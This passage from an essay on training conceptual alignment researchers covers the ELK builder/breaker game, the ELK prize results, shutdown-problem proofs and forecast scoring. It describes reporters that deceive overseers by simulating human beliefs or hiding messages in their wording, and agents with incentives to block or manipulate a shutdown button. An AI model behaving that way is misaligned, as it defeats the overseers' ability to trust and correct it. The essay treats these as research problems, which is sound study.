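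Charig and colleagues asked the broader question of which treatment was most cost-effective. They estimated that open surgery cost the health service £3,500 per patient and the keyhole operation £1,861. They also studied a third treatment, which breaks up stones with shock waves. It succeeded in 92 per cent of patients and was the cheapest of the three. The puzzle compares only A and B, which rules out the good question of whether other treatments should be included.

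The mentor can guard against a narrow answer key by collecting several accepted framings beforehand and giving credit for any that leads to the right choice when he changes the story. A learner with a good framing that nobody has published will still lose marks, unless the mentor is willing to argue it through with her. This also leaves the deeper difficulty that even a well-chosen puzzle supplies the question.

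### Which alignment questions have known resolutions?

Few conceptual questions in alignment have answers that the whole field accepts. Raemon writes that the most respected researchers still disagree deeply about many foundational issues, including what counts as progress. In a discussion under *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, one commenter says that basic questions such as "what are values" have "basically not been addressed", partly because people discussing them have picked the wrong question to investigate. That is one person's opinion, but it would be hard to name a basic question with an agreed answer.

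The problems with the clearest solutions are mathematical. *Fixed Points* includes a formal open problem in decision theory and a post that offers a solution to a related puzzle, the converse Lawvere problem. Roughly, the problem is whether a collection of agents could contain, for every continuous way of responding to other agents, a member that responds that way. A learner with the right background could attempt it, then compare their answer with the post's. The Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong, also has an *Exercises Problem Sets* tag for problems that have solutions or at least a clear feedback loop.

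A few conceptual points come close to working as graded exercises. Suppose a learner has never read about AI risk, and her mentor asks why a machine would resist being switched off if nobody gave it a wish to survive. She might ask whether machines can have instincts, and make no progress. If she asks instead which tasks a machine can finish after it is switched off, she will soon reach Stuart Russell's point that a machine with a task has a reason to preserve itself. Most alignment researchers accept that reasoning, though they disagree about how much it implies for the systems people build. But most mentees have read it before they meet a mentor.

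With examples like this, the answer key is somewhat less independent. Pearl's resolution rests on a proof, and anyone can check it by simulation. A "known resolution" in alignment often rests only on agreement among researchers, who may share the same mistakes. Problems from statistics or physics have reliable answer keys but are less like the work she wants to do. She probably needs both kinds of problem, but should put less trust in a match with an alignment answer key.

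Failed proposals are a more plentiful source of alignment exercises. The alignment researcher johnswentworth titled a 2022 essay *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*. If he is right, mentors already know the standard objections to those ideas and can use them as an answer key. The learner gets an old proposal without the objections and tries to work out what is wrong with it.

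## Can the search for counterexamples give immediate feedback?

A learner can often tell that she has found the flaw in an old proposal without checking the mentor's list of objections, because a single counterexample is enough to refute a definition, or a safety plan that is supposed to work in every situation.

Paul Christiano, who founded a non-profit research group called the Alignment Research Center, made this search for failures into a working method.

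### The builder and the breaker

The method is a game between a builder, who proposes a way of training an AI system, and a breaker, who describes how it could go wrong. One researcher can play both parts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) divides each round into five steps.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which is a possible world where the strategy might fail.
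3. The builder says what he hopes the system will learn in that world.
4. The breaker describes something bad that the system could learn instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is implausible, and can ask for more detail in the hope of exposing a contradiction.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy.

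Both players start out vague. The builder may offer a general idea, such as training on examples that people are sure about, and the breaker tries to defeat every version of it at once. The builder adds detail only if that fails. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* calls these stages the "early game" and the "late game", and applies them to clarifying concepts as well as to training plans. Soares played a short early game against himself when he proposed a definition of reasoning about the real world and broke it with the hunter-gatherer's forest.

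A single story can end a round only because Christiano and colleagues want strategies that work in the worst case. The breaker has to show only that the failure is possible. If the goal were a plan that would probably work, the players would have to estimate how likely each story was, which is much slower and invites more disagreement. Christiano and colleagues chose the worst-case standard partly because they fear that a method that works on AI systems of human ability could break down soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop a new one. They also count speed as an advantage, since they can test ideas on very simple imaginary cases without waiting for experiments.

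### Three rounds with a diamond

In their example, an AI system operates the defences of a vault that holds a diamond, and these defences are too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The system then carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. But a video can look perfect even if a robber has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera.

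If the predictor can foresee the misleading video, it must in some sense know about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to reveal such facts honestly. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The builder first proposes training the reporter on situations simple enough that people know the right answers, hoping that it will stay honest in harder ones. As a test case, the breaker supposes that the predictor and the human model the world with different Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has one for where the diamond is. The builder hopes for a reporter that translates from the predictor's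 network to the human's. The breaker replies that training might instead produce a reporter that works out what a human would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

The two reporters give identical answers in training, because people judge the easy cases correctly. Their answers differ when a robber leaves a perfect fake, since the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is still there. Training gives no reason to prefer the translator, and it favours the simulator if the people supplying the answers ever make a mistake, because the simulator reproduces the mistake.

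In the next round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives wrong answers in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a human who checks all hundred. This reporter does as well in training as the translator, but it will miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

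The builder then suggests using AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. The breaker answers that finding such facts by training a large network may take far less computation than any science that people can follow, so people could still lag behind when given the same amount of computation.

A mentor can turn these rounds into exercises by hiding the next move. A learner who plays the breaker checks her answer by asking whether her bad reporter would pass every training example and still lie elsewhere, which she can mostly do without anyone else's opinion.

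Christiano and colleagues also limit what counts as a counterexample. The breaker has to show that the system understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. This rules out borderline cases but allows clear questions, such as whether a diamond is in a room. The limit is sensible, given how easily the order of the trolley cases swayed philosophers.

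### 197 attempts at the same exercise

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes to anyone who could play the builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) listed nine features of the world that had defeated earlier strategies, such as tampering that no later action could reveal. Entrants could win without solving the problem if their proposal forced the breaker to come up with a new counterexample. Such a proposal earned at least $5,000, and up to $50,000 if the idea was new to the judges and either looked sufficiently promising or took a new idea to break.

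Entrants could also send a rough outline first. The judges promised to reply, if they had time, with something like "this qualifies", "this might qualify" along with an issue to fix, "we can't easily understand this", "this is unlikely to qualify" or "this definitely doesn't". A mentor could use the same scale.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, along with 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. About one entry in six won a prize, and none won the top amount offered. The judges sorted about 90 per cent of the entries into families according to the counterexample that defeated them. The table lists five of these families.

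| Builder's idea | Breaker's reply |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that change with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator says the same thing whenever the video is the same. | The simulator can use that state like a roll of the dice, to pick one of the stories that fit the video. |
| Reward answers that help another AI system, for example to reconstruct what the predictor is computing. | The reporter can hide messages in its wording, or in its answers about things that nobody can check. |
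| Penalise sudden changes in the answers when the world has changed only slightly. | The predictor might describe the world in sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change with a huge effect on the meaning. |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors, updating each one only a little. | A stronger predictor may begin to use a completely different way of predicting, and a simulator may be the cheapest reporter to add for it. |
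| Let the predictor pass some of its work to a model of human reasoning, so that an honest translation is useful to it. | The predictor can describe an invented world with a computer in it, and get the human model to work out what the computer does. |

The entries in the second row show that the judges in effect graded a proposal by how much the breaker had to assume to defeat it, which is a much finer grade than pass or fail. The judges thought that a reporter could always hide messages in its wording, so a proposal that this trick defeated got only an honourable mention. Some entrants blocked the trick, for instance by allowing only short answers and checking them for consistency. To defeat those proposals, the breaker had to assume that the reporter could hide messages in more obscure facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Those proposals won prizes because this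 was an extra pessimistic assumption about the world.

The proposals resembled one another more than the judges had expected, and the judges had already considered most of the approaches. This supports johnswentworth's claim that newcomers start with the same few ideas. Mentors can also use the families of proposals and their counterexamples as an answer key, giving a learner a family and asking for the counterexample.

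The contest doesn't show that anyone improved, because the judges didn't test the entrants before or after, and people who enter such contests are probably already keen and able. But it shows that a single standard can sort nearly two hundred attempts at a conceptual problem, though the judges admit that they made many fuzzy judgement calls and no doubt plenty of mistakes, and that their standards shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest.

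### Arguing with the breaker

An exchange in the comments on the results shows how a counterexample can go wrong. An entrant with an honourable mention proposed training a network to generate the predictor's internal state from a question and its answer. To answer a new question, the system would choose whichever answer made the actual state most likely. The judges grouped this with the proposals that hidden messages defeat, but the entrant replied that his network would gain nothing by hiding messages.

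Christiano conceded he might have misunderstood the proposal, and several comments later he realised he had been looking at a different submission from the same person. He agreed that the idea seemed more promising than proposals that fail because of hidden messages. He then sketched a new counterexample, which he described as not yet formal and somewhat harder to make work. The entrant got very good feedback, but only by arguing with his judge, and a beginner who accepted the first verdict would have learned something false about her idea.

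A learner can also lose a round without finding out why. A commenter under a forum copy of *Prizes for ELK proposals* posted two sketches that the judges thought the existing counterexamples covered, and asked the judges to explain why. The learner needs to hear which bad reporter would pass the training she proposed and where it would give false answers. A mentor who only says that an old counterexample applies gives her an opinion, much like a grade.

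Breakers make mistakes too. Christiano told a story in which an AI system models the world by simulating physics in fine detail, then realized this was impossible because the computer running the simulation would be part of the world it had to simulate. He recreated the same difficulty by supposing instead that the system's model was merely unlike any that people use. The mentor should therefore let the learner attack the counterexamples he gives, which is what the fifth step is for.

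The players may also disagree about the rules. Another commenter on the results argued that insisting on a strategy that works for every possible predictor "locks out the most promising directions", because a solution has to exploit known structure in the system. If he is right, a learner who practises under the worst-case rule will learn to reject good ideas. A mentor could play some rounds under a looser rule that lets the builder make an assumption about the predictor, but then the players have to argue about how plausible the assumption is, which makes feedback much slower.

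### When the counterexample is a proof

The breaker's case leaves less room for argument when it is mathematical. The shutdown problem, for example, is to design an agent that turns off when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise does its job well. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and three co-authors examined some proposals and couldn't show that any met all the paper's requirements.

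Suppose an agent scores 100 points for finishing its work and 10 for shutting down when someone presses the button. If the chance of a press is *p*, it expects 100 × (1 − *p*) + 10 × *p* points, so it gains by keeping people from pressing the button. A builder can fix this by giving the agent another 90 points whenever someone presses the button, so that it expects 100 points whatever *p* is. Stuart Armstrong developed this idea, which is called utility indifference.

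More generally, let *N* be the score that the agent expects from an action if nobody presses the button, and *S* the score it expects if somebody does. The builder adds *N* − *S* after a press, and the agent expects:

(1 − *p*) × *N* + *p* × (*S* + *N* − *S*) = *N*

The chance of a press has dropped out, as the builder hoped, but so has *S*, so the agent doesn't care what happens after a press. It has no incentive to stop anyone from pressing the button, but it won't maintain the shutdown mechanism if doing so would lower its score by one point, so the button may no longer work.

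The breaker has a second attack, because *N* is an average over only the cases in which nobody presses the button. Suppose the agent's work goes well half the time, scoring 100, and badly the other half, scoring 0, so *N* is 50. If the agent arranges for somebody to press the button only when the work is going badly, *N* rises to 100. The agent was supposed to be indifferent to the button, but it now has a strong reason to get it pressed. Researchers call this managing the news.

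A learner can find either flaw with school algebra, and nobody can dispute it once she writes it down. The AI Alignment Awards, which opened in late 2022, held one contest on the shutdown problem and another on goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The organisers wanted short essays, mainly from people who had never done alignment research.

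The AI Alignment Awards drew 118 submissions and gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions of $1,000. Some prizes rewarded understanding more than success. One judge wrote that an $11,000 entry on goal misgeneralization wasn't a particularly promising proposal but showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. The published results comment on only the seven winners, in a few sentences each, so other entrants learned less from them than ELK entrants learned from the list of counterexamples. When machine learning researchers objected that the judges came from a small circle, the organisers replied that problems like these were not yet defined well enough for precise grading.

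Two of the winning entries were proofs. Maximilian Snyder considered an agent that should pursue some goal while being indifferent to an event such as its own shutdown. He stated two reasonable conditions:

- If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher average score.
- If one action has the higher average score both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

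He proved that no agent can satisfy both without going round in circles. The four actions below, with invented numbers, show how this happens.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The agent must prefer A to B, because they carry the same chance of shutdown and A has the higher average. It must prefer B to C, because B scores higher whether or not shutdown happens. In the same way, it must prefer C to D and D to A, so whichever action it chooses, it prefers another. A mentor could give a learner the two conditions and ask her to construct four actions that produce this cycle. She would know within a minute whether her actions worked.

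A proof settles whether an agent can satisfy the conditions, but not whether they are the right conditions, so the learner gets an exact answer to a question that experts may later decide was badly posed. A commenter on the announcement considered the technical side of the shutdown problem mostly solved and listed several papers with their own proofs. In a comment on Akash (2023), *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, the researcher Ryan Carey argued that the usual requirements are not quite what a safety guarantee needs, and proposed a different property.

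### What survival is worth

The game meets several criteria of deliberate practice. Each attempt has a defined goal, the breaker can reply within minutes, and the builder uses the reply to revise the proposal. But a proposal may survive an afternoon only because the breaker was weak.

Suppose that 90 of every 100 proposals have a fatal flaw, and that someone skilled at finding counterexamples finds 70 per cent of the flaws in an afternoon. They refute 63 proposals and leave 37 unrefuted, 10 of which are sound. A surviving proposal therefore has a 27 per cent chance of being sound, up from 10 per cent. A beginner who finds only 20 per cent of the flaws leaves 82 unrefuted, so survival raises the chance only to 12 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a learner should hardly ever be reassured when she fails to refute her own idea.

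In the contest, the 32 winning entries had survived every counterexample on the published list, but the judges already had new ones that defeated the main families of winners. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that even if they succeed, they will only have a strategy that looks good on paper and is ready for testing.

The learner can at least get a score for how well she finds flaws, which a mentor can't give for most conceptual skills. The mentor gives her twenty old proposals with known flaws, allows half an hour for each, and counts the flaws she finds. He should include a few proved statements to check whether she reports flaws that aren't there. If the share she finds rises from 20 to 50 per cent over some months, she has improved at finding the kinds of flaws on the test.

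### AI models as breakers

An AI model can play the breaker at any hour, and can attack the same proposal as many times as the learner wants. How much the learner should trust it depends on how often it finds real flaws and how often it reports flaws that aren't there. The Conceptual Reasoning Index doesn't measure either, because it tests how well a model grades other people's critiques, and a model could do that well and still be poor at coming up with objections itself.

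Developers may also find it hard to train better breakers. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that people can check an AI's general abilities against objective measures such as revenue, but can evaluate alignment only by human judgement, which may be faulty. A breaker trained on such judgements could learn to produce objections that merely sound good. This problem matters much less when the objection is a case that the learner can verify. She can check the arithmetic if a model gives her four actions that supposedly produce a circle. But if it gives her a supposedly plausible story about a future system, she has to rely on the model's judgement and her own intuition.

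She should therefore check a model's replies, and she shouldn't count "I found no problems" as evidence until she has tested the model on proposals with known flaws. The mentor has to disguise those proposals, since the model's training data probably includes material about the ELK contest. She should also write down her own objections before asking for the model's, or the model will be doing the part she meant to practise.

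### Practising the builder's part

A learner could play this game for a year and become a strong critic without ever proposing a substantial idea. Each counterexample gives the breaker a clear result, while the builder mostly learns that her ideas fail, and may start to offer only timid ones. If the learner spends her time where the feedback is best, she will drift towards criticism without deciding to.

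But refutations help builders, because a good one narrows the search. The idea of letting a trusted person operate the vault came directly from asking what the human simulator couldn't imitate. An impossibility proof narrows the search further, since any solution has to break one of the proof's assumptions. Nate Soares, who judged Snyder's entry, expected people to use it this way, by asking which condition each new proposal gives up and why.

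Elliott Thornley, whose entry won $16,000, did this. He proved two theorems which together imply, roughly, that the more useful an agent is, the more situations there are in which it will try to prevent or cause the button being pressed. For each assumption, he then asked whether designers could build an agent that broke it and whether that would help. He chose to break the assumption that an agent can always rank two options or regard them as exactly equal. People often can't. Someone torn between two careers, for example, may stay torn after one offers slightly more money. Thornley proposed training agents to similarly lack a preference between being shut down sooner and later. He also listed several ways this might fail.

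A mentor can set the same exercise on a smaller scale by giving the learner Snyder's two conditions and the circle, and asking her to weaken one condition so that the circle disappears. Suppose she drops the second and tells the agent to maximise its average score. The circle disappears because the agent now prefers A and C to B and D. But the agent will also spend resources to influence its chance of shutdown whenever that raises the average, which is the behaviour the condition was meant to prevent. She sees immediately that she has removed the contradiction, and a few minutes later that she has allowed this behaviour. Then she has to think of a weaker condition that still removes the circle but allows less of it.

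## Can people learn by predicting how their own views will change?

A learner who has just fixed a problem in a definition usually has some sense of whether the fix will last. She can record this as a revision forecast, her estimated probability that she will later change a stated view or framing. Scoring the forecast doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, because it predicts only her own later opinion.

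### Writing the forecast and scoring it

The mentee writes down her framing, the probability that she will still endorse it in four weeks, and the part she thinks is most likely to break. Suppose she wonders when a machine has a goal, and decides it depends on whether the machine would find another way to the same result if its first way were blocked. She gives this framing a 70 per cent chance of lasting. She thinks "the same result" is the weak point, because she isn't sure who decides which results count as the same.

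Three weeks later, a friend remarks that a river finds its way around a fallen rock and still reaches the sea. The mentee doesn't think a river has a goal, so she drops the framing. She learns that she was too confident and that the problem was in a part she hadn't worried about. She had let "find" cover anything that happens to end up in the same place.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score. Each forecast is scored as the squared difference between the mentee's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if she still endorses the framing and 0 if she doesn't. Her Brier score is the average over all her forecasts, and lower is better.

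| Framing | Probability of still endorsing it | Still endorsed after four weeks? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.3 | No | 0.09 |

Her squared errors add up to 0.79, so her Brier score is 0.158. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, so she seems to have some idea which of her framings will last, though five forecasts are far too few to be sure.

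Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a framing has a 70 per cent chance of lasting, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while an exaggerated forecast of 0.9 has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

A mentee who writes three forecasts a week will have about 150 scored forecasts in a year, but each result arrives a month after the forecast. A commenter on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* notes that forecasting feedback is slow and carries little information each time. He suggests that forecasters write out their reasoning, so that they can learn something about every step of it from the result. Naming the part most likely to break is a small version of this.

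### Predictions that would change a plan

Raemon also makes forecasts about his own work. When he practises on the puzzle video game *Baba Is You*, he writes "PROMISING" whenever an idea feels compelling, and predicts whether his current approach is on the right track. This resembles a revision forecast, except that the outcome depends on whether his approach solves the puzzle, so he can't persuade himself that he has solved a level when he hasn't.

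Raemon's projects, unlike puzzles, don't determine what he should predict, so he has to choose. *Fluent, Cruxy Predictions* (Raemon, 2024) recommends looking for cruxes, which are things that would change one's decision if they turned out a certain way. Ten days before a workshop he was running, Raemon and a colleague each wrote predictions about it. One of the colleague's predictions was that within six months a participant would set a ten-minute timer to brainstorm strategies. This result wouldn't have changed Raemon's plans, because he expected his first workshop to have plenty of problems whatever happened. He instead asked whether people would pay for such a workshop and whether his boss would want him to continue. He then made price the most important question on the feedback form.

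Some cruxes are too vague to observe, so he instead predicts his own later judgement, for instance that in a year he will think a decision was "pretty clearly correct". The word "clearly" matters because the answer to "was it a good idea?" is so often "maybe" that nobody could score the prediction without it. He also asks the question in both directions. Someone who thinks she will probably be clearly glad to have left her job, and also that she will probably clearly regret it, can see that her expectations contradict each other without waiting a year.

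A mentee can word her forecasts in the same way. "I will clearly think this was the right question" is easier to score than "I will still like this framing", and "I will have spent another month on it" is easier still.

Raemon acknowledges that he hasn't shown that any of this works. He writes that fewer than half of the techniques that felt this promising to him have worked out, and that he is inventing this one because he can't tell whether his projects are worthwhile. By the time of *Finding Cruxes* (2026), he had come to think that most of the near-term benefit comes from finding the crux, and that turning it into a graded forecast helps only in the long run. One reader's experience fits this. After making four forecasts about the output and impact of a research project, a commenter on *Fluent, Cruxy Predictions* realised the same day, before any forecast had been scored, that some of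 the outcomes they had been expecting were unlikely unless they worked to bring them about.

He adds that it is easier to practise changing one's mind about decisions than about philosophy or physics, because a mistaken abstract belief rarely has consequences that would expose it. This is a serious difficulty for conceptual researchers, whose views are mostly abstract. A mentee can partly get around it by tying each framing to a decision, such as which paper to read next or whether to drop the topic.

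### What today's probability implies about next month's

Probability theory lets the mentee check some of her forecasts immediately. Suppose she gives a 70 per cent probability to a definite claim, such as "this framing sorts all the clear cases correctly". (A framing as a whole isn't true or false, so she needs a claim about it.) She plans to read a critical paper, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it contains a good counterexample, which would reduce her probability to 30 per cent. If it doesn't, she should become more confident, and the rules of probability fix by how much:

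0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.7

Her probability must rise to exactly 0.8, so that the average of her possible later probabilities equals today's. On LessWrong, *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes this rule, known there by the same name, as a balance between a small chance of strong evidence one way and a large chance of weak evidence the other way. She can therefore predict that her confidence will probably rise a little, but not that it will rise on average. If she expects an average rise, she already has a reason to be more confident, and the advice on the AI Alignment Forum is to make the change now.

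This gives the mentee a two-minute test. Suppose she is 70 per cent confident in the claim today and 95 per cent confident that she will still endorse the framing in four weeks. She expects to be 90 per cent confident in the claim if she still endorses the framing, and 20 per cent if she doesn't. Her expected later probability is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.87, which doesn't match today's 0.70, so at least one of her four numbers must be wrong. She may be underrating the evidence she has or underestimating how likely she is to find a flaw.

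The rule sets the average of the credences someone should expect to hold later, but not how widely they spread. A commenter on *Your Future Self’s Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You* points out that someone at 50 per cent may reasonably expect to still be at 50 per cent next year, or to reach 0 or 100 per cent in five minutes, depending on what evidence is coming. The rule also assumes that she will change her mind only because of evidence. If she expects to forget the objections, or to adopt the views of the people around her, her later opinion doesn't show what she should think today.

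### How much should a view move?

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows how much a person's probabilities should move if they update correctly on evidence. On average, their movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in their probability, equals the fall in their uncertainty. The uncertainty of a probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is one half and 0 when *p* is 0 or 1.

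The proof takes a few lines. If a probability moves from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

The first bracket on the right is already known when the person is at *p*. By the expectation rule, *q* equals *p* on average, so the second bracket averages zero, and the product does too. The same holds for each later step.

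One of their examples uses two fair coins. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 0.25. After a first head it rises to 0.5, and after a second it rises to 1, so the movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. A head followed by a tail gives the same movement. After a first tail the probability drops to 0 and stays there, so the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. The first toss is equally likely to be a head or a tail, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

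Now suppose that a mentee's probability for some claim goes 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9, 1 as she reads and talks to people, and that the claim does turn out to be true. Her movement is

0.3² + 0.4² + 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.51

Her uncertainty fell by 0.25, so her movement of 0.51 was about twice a reasonable person's average. But that average covers many paths, and evidence sometimes does point one way and then the other. Since movement can't be negative and averages 0.25, up to 49 per cent of reasonable paths from 0.5 to certainty could move this much (0.25 ÷ 0.51). Augenblick and Rabin prove in a 2019 working paper that a single such path is surprising, at the usual 5 per cent level, if its movement exceeds about 2.07, and their calculations suggest the true limit is nearer 1.31. A single path with very little movement proves nothing either, because a belief can creep towards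 certainty in tiny steps.

Many paths are much more informative than one. Augenblick and Rabin's results imply that the movement of one reasonable path from 0.5 to certainty has a standard deviation of at most 0.56. The average of 40 independent paths therefore has a standard deviation of at most 0.56 ÷ √40 ≈ 0.09. If a mentee's 40 paths averaged 0.51, she would be about three standard deviations too high, and she probably overreacts to what she reads and hears. This calculation assumes that the paths are independent, which may not be true, because one persuasive essay can change ten of a researcher's views at once.

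The test works between any two dates, even if no one ever finds out whether the claim is true, which makes it unusually suitable for conceptual work. If a mentee's probability goes 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, her movement is 0.16, but she is as uncertain as when she started. If most of her records look like this, she is probably agreeing with whoever spoke to her last.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to predictions by more than 3,000 forecasters about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20 per cent more than their uncertainty fell. Those who moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others, so the test seems to measure a stable habit. If so, a mentor could reasonably tell a mentee that she changes her mind too readily, but the finding doesn't show that this feedback would make her change it less.

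In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Most of what a conceptual researcher hears is weak evidence, such as a raised eyebrow or a clever analogy, while an impossibility proof is very strong evidence. She may well change her view too much after each conversation and too little after the proof. These errors could offset each other and make the total change in her views look normal, so she should record what prompted each change and total the changes from weak and strong evidence separately.

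The test also can't detect a bad update from *p* = 0.5, because the bracket (2*p* − 1) is then zero and the two quantities match wherever she moves next. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take about a dozen paths that start at 0.5 and end in certainty. Conceptual views seldom reach certainty, so a mentee would need many more paths.

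### Forecasting a slower judgement

Two projects have used someone's later, more careful judgement as the answer key. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a 2019 experiment with forecasters on LessWrong. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, picked ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. One was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industry than continental Europe's. Like many claims in conceptual research, it is vague and takes a good deal of judgement to assess.

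Van Nostrand spent three minutes on each claim and recorded how probable she expected to think it was after ten more hours of research. This was effectively a revision forecast, though she gave a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Nineteen forecasters, many of them experienced, then predicted how probable she would judge each claim after researching it for about 45 minutes. The team chose eight of the ten claims at random, and she spent a total of six hours judging them.

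The team scored forecasts by the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome, so 0 is perfect and lower numbers are worse. The average forecast of the nineteen scored about −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70 per cent to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute forecasts scored about −4, roughly the score for giving such an event 5 per cent. A group of paid online workers did about as badly.

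Van Nostrand predicted her own conclusions surprisingly poorly, but she had little time, while the forecasters had weeks. The team suspects that much of the forecasters' advantage came from spreading their probabilities more widely. A mentee who starts forecasting how her own views will change will probably also leave too little room for surprise, but she should be able to see this from a few months of scores.

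The answer key was also less independent than it could have been, because Van Nostrand saw the sources the forecasters had found, with their opinions removed, before she judged the claims. The forecasters may therefore have influenced the conclusions they were trying to predict. The team checked her consistency by having her spend three more hours on each of two claims and, a week later, reread her notes on the others and judge them again. She appeared highly consistent, but anyone who rereads her own notes is likely to repeat any mistakes in them.

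The other project came from Ought, a non-profit research organisation, and the University of Oxford. The researchers wanted to train AI systems to predict the judgements people make after taking time to think and look things up. One such judgement could take five hours, so they planned to collect mostly quick judgements of the same questions. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) report that more than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgements. For estimation puzzles, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, people gave a probability after 15 seconds and could change it during the next minute and again in the three minutes after that. For statements by politicians, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and people could search the web.

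The models did poorly. On the estimation puzzles, the best model had an average squared error of 0.098, compared with 0.138 for always predicting that a person would end up at 50 per cent. On the political statements, the best model barely improved on this constant guess, with 0.123 against 0.137. Two of the researchers also tried to predict the slow judgements. They found it very hard and did about as well as simple models. One colleague had spent about 400 hours on the project, which Ought considered a lot of work for little scientific gain.

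Part of the trouble was that a few more minutes of thought changed too few people's judgements to leave much to predict. The mentee faces the same risk if she doesn't think about her framing during the four weeks. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2018) reports that people expect to weigh more information before deciding than they actually do. She may therefore expect a month's reading to test her framing, but make up her mind after the second paper.

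Evans and colleagues also tried predicting that every person would give the true answer with complete confidence. This did much worse than guessing 50 per cent, with an error of 0.216 on the puzzles and 0.242 on the political statements. What people believe after careful thought can be very different from the truth, so a forecaster can predict their beliefs without knowing the true answer.

Both projects were about predicting judgements, and neither tested whether people improve with practice. Ought's researchers began a third task that was closer to conceptual research, in which machine learning researchers would judge how useful a paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

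### Perfect scores for stable mistakes

The worst problem with revision forecasts is that a person who is wrong and never finds out can score perfectly. The typhoid doctor, for example, would have had an excellent record. Suppose a mentee wrongly concludes from the kidney stone puzzle that one should always trust the figures for the separate groups. She gives a 95 per cent probability that she will still believe this in four weeks, and she does, so her squared error is 0.0025. Augenblick and Rabin's test doesn't detect the mistake either, because a probability that never changes has no movement and no fall in uncertainty.

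Learning can even worsen a mentee's score. A mentee who moves to an unfamiliar topic and has to rethink her framing every week will find her views hard to predict, while one who stays with what she knows will score well by always forecasting a 95 per cent chance that her view will survive. Comparing their scores would be misleading. A mentor should compare a mentee's score only with what she would have scored by forecasting her usual survival rate every time, and only on questions of similar difficulty.

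A framing's survival means more if it has been challenged. The mentee and her mentor can agree on the challenges beforehand, for example two hours with a good breaker and one paper from a school that disagrees with her. She then forecasts whether the framing will survive them. Part of her forecast can instead be about an event that doesn't depend on her opinion, such as whether the breaker will find a case that the framing misclassifies.

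Scoring her forecasts also gives her a motive not to change her mind. If she forecast 0.9 and still endorses the framing, her squared error is 0.01, but if she admits that it was a mistake, her squared error is 0.81. This can affect her even if she is honest, because people find reasons to keep a view they have publicly bet on. The mentor shouldn't use the scores to decide whom to recommend for a job, because that would make the motive far stronger.

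### Blind re-reading and a second framing

The mentor can weaken the motive by hiding the forecast until the mentee has reassessed her framing. After she hands it in, he asks someone else to restate it in plain words, along with three other framings of the same confusion. Four weeks later, she reads all four without their authors' names, writes down what is wrong with each, and says which she would work with. She will often recognise her own idea, and the restatement may lose something important, but she has to compare her idea with the others instead of asking herself whether she still likes it.

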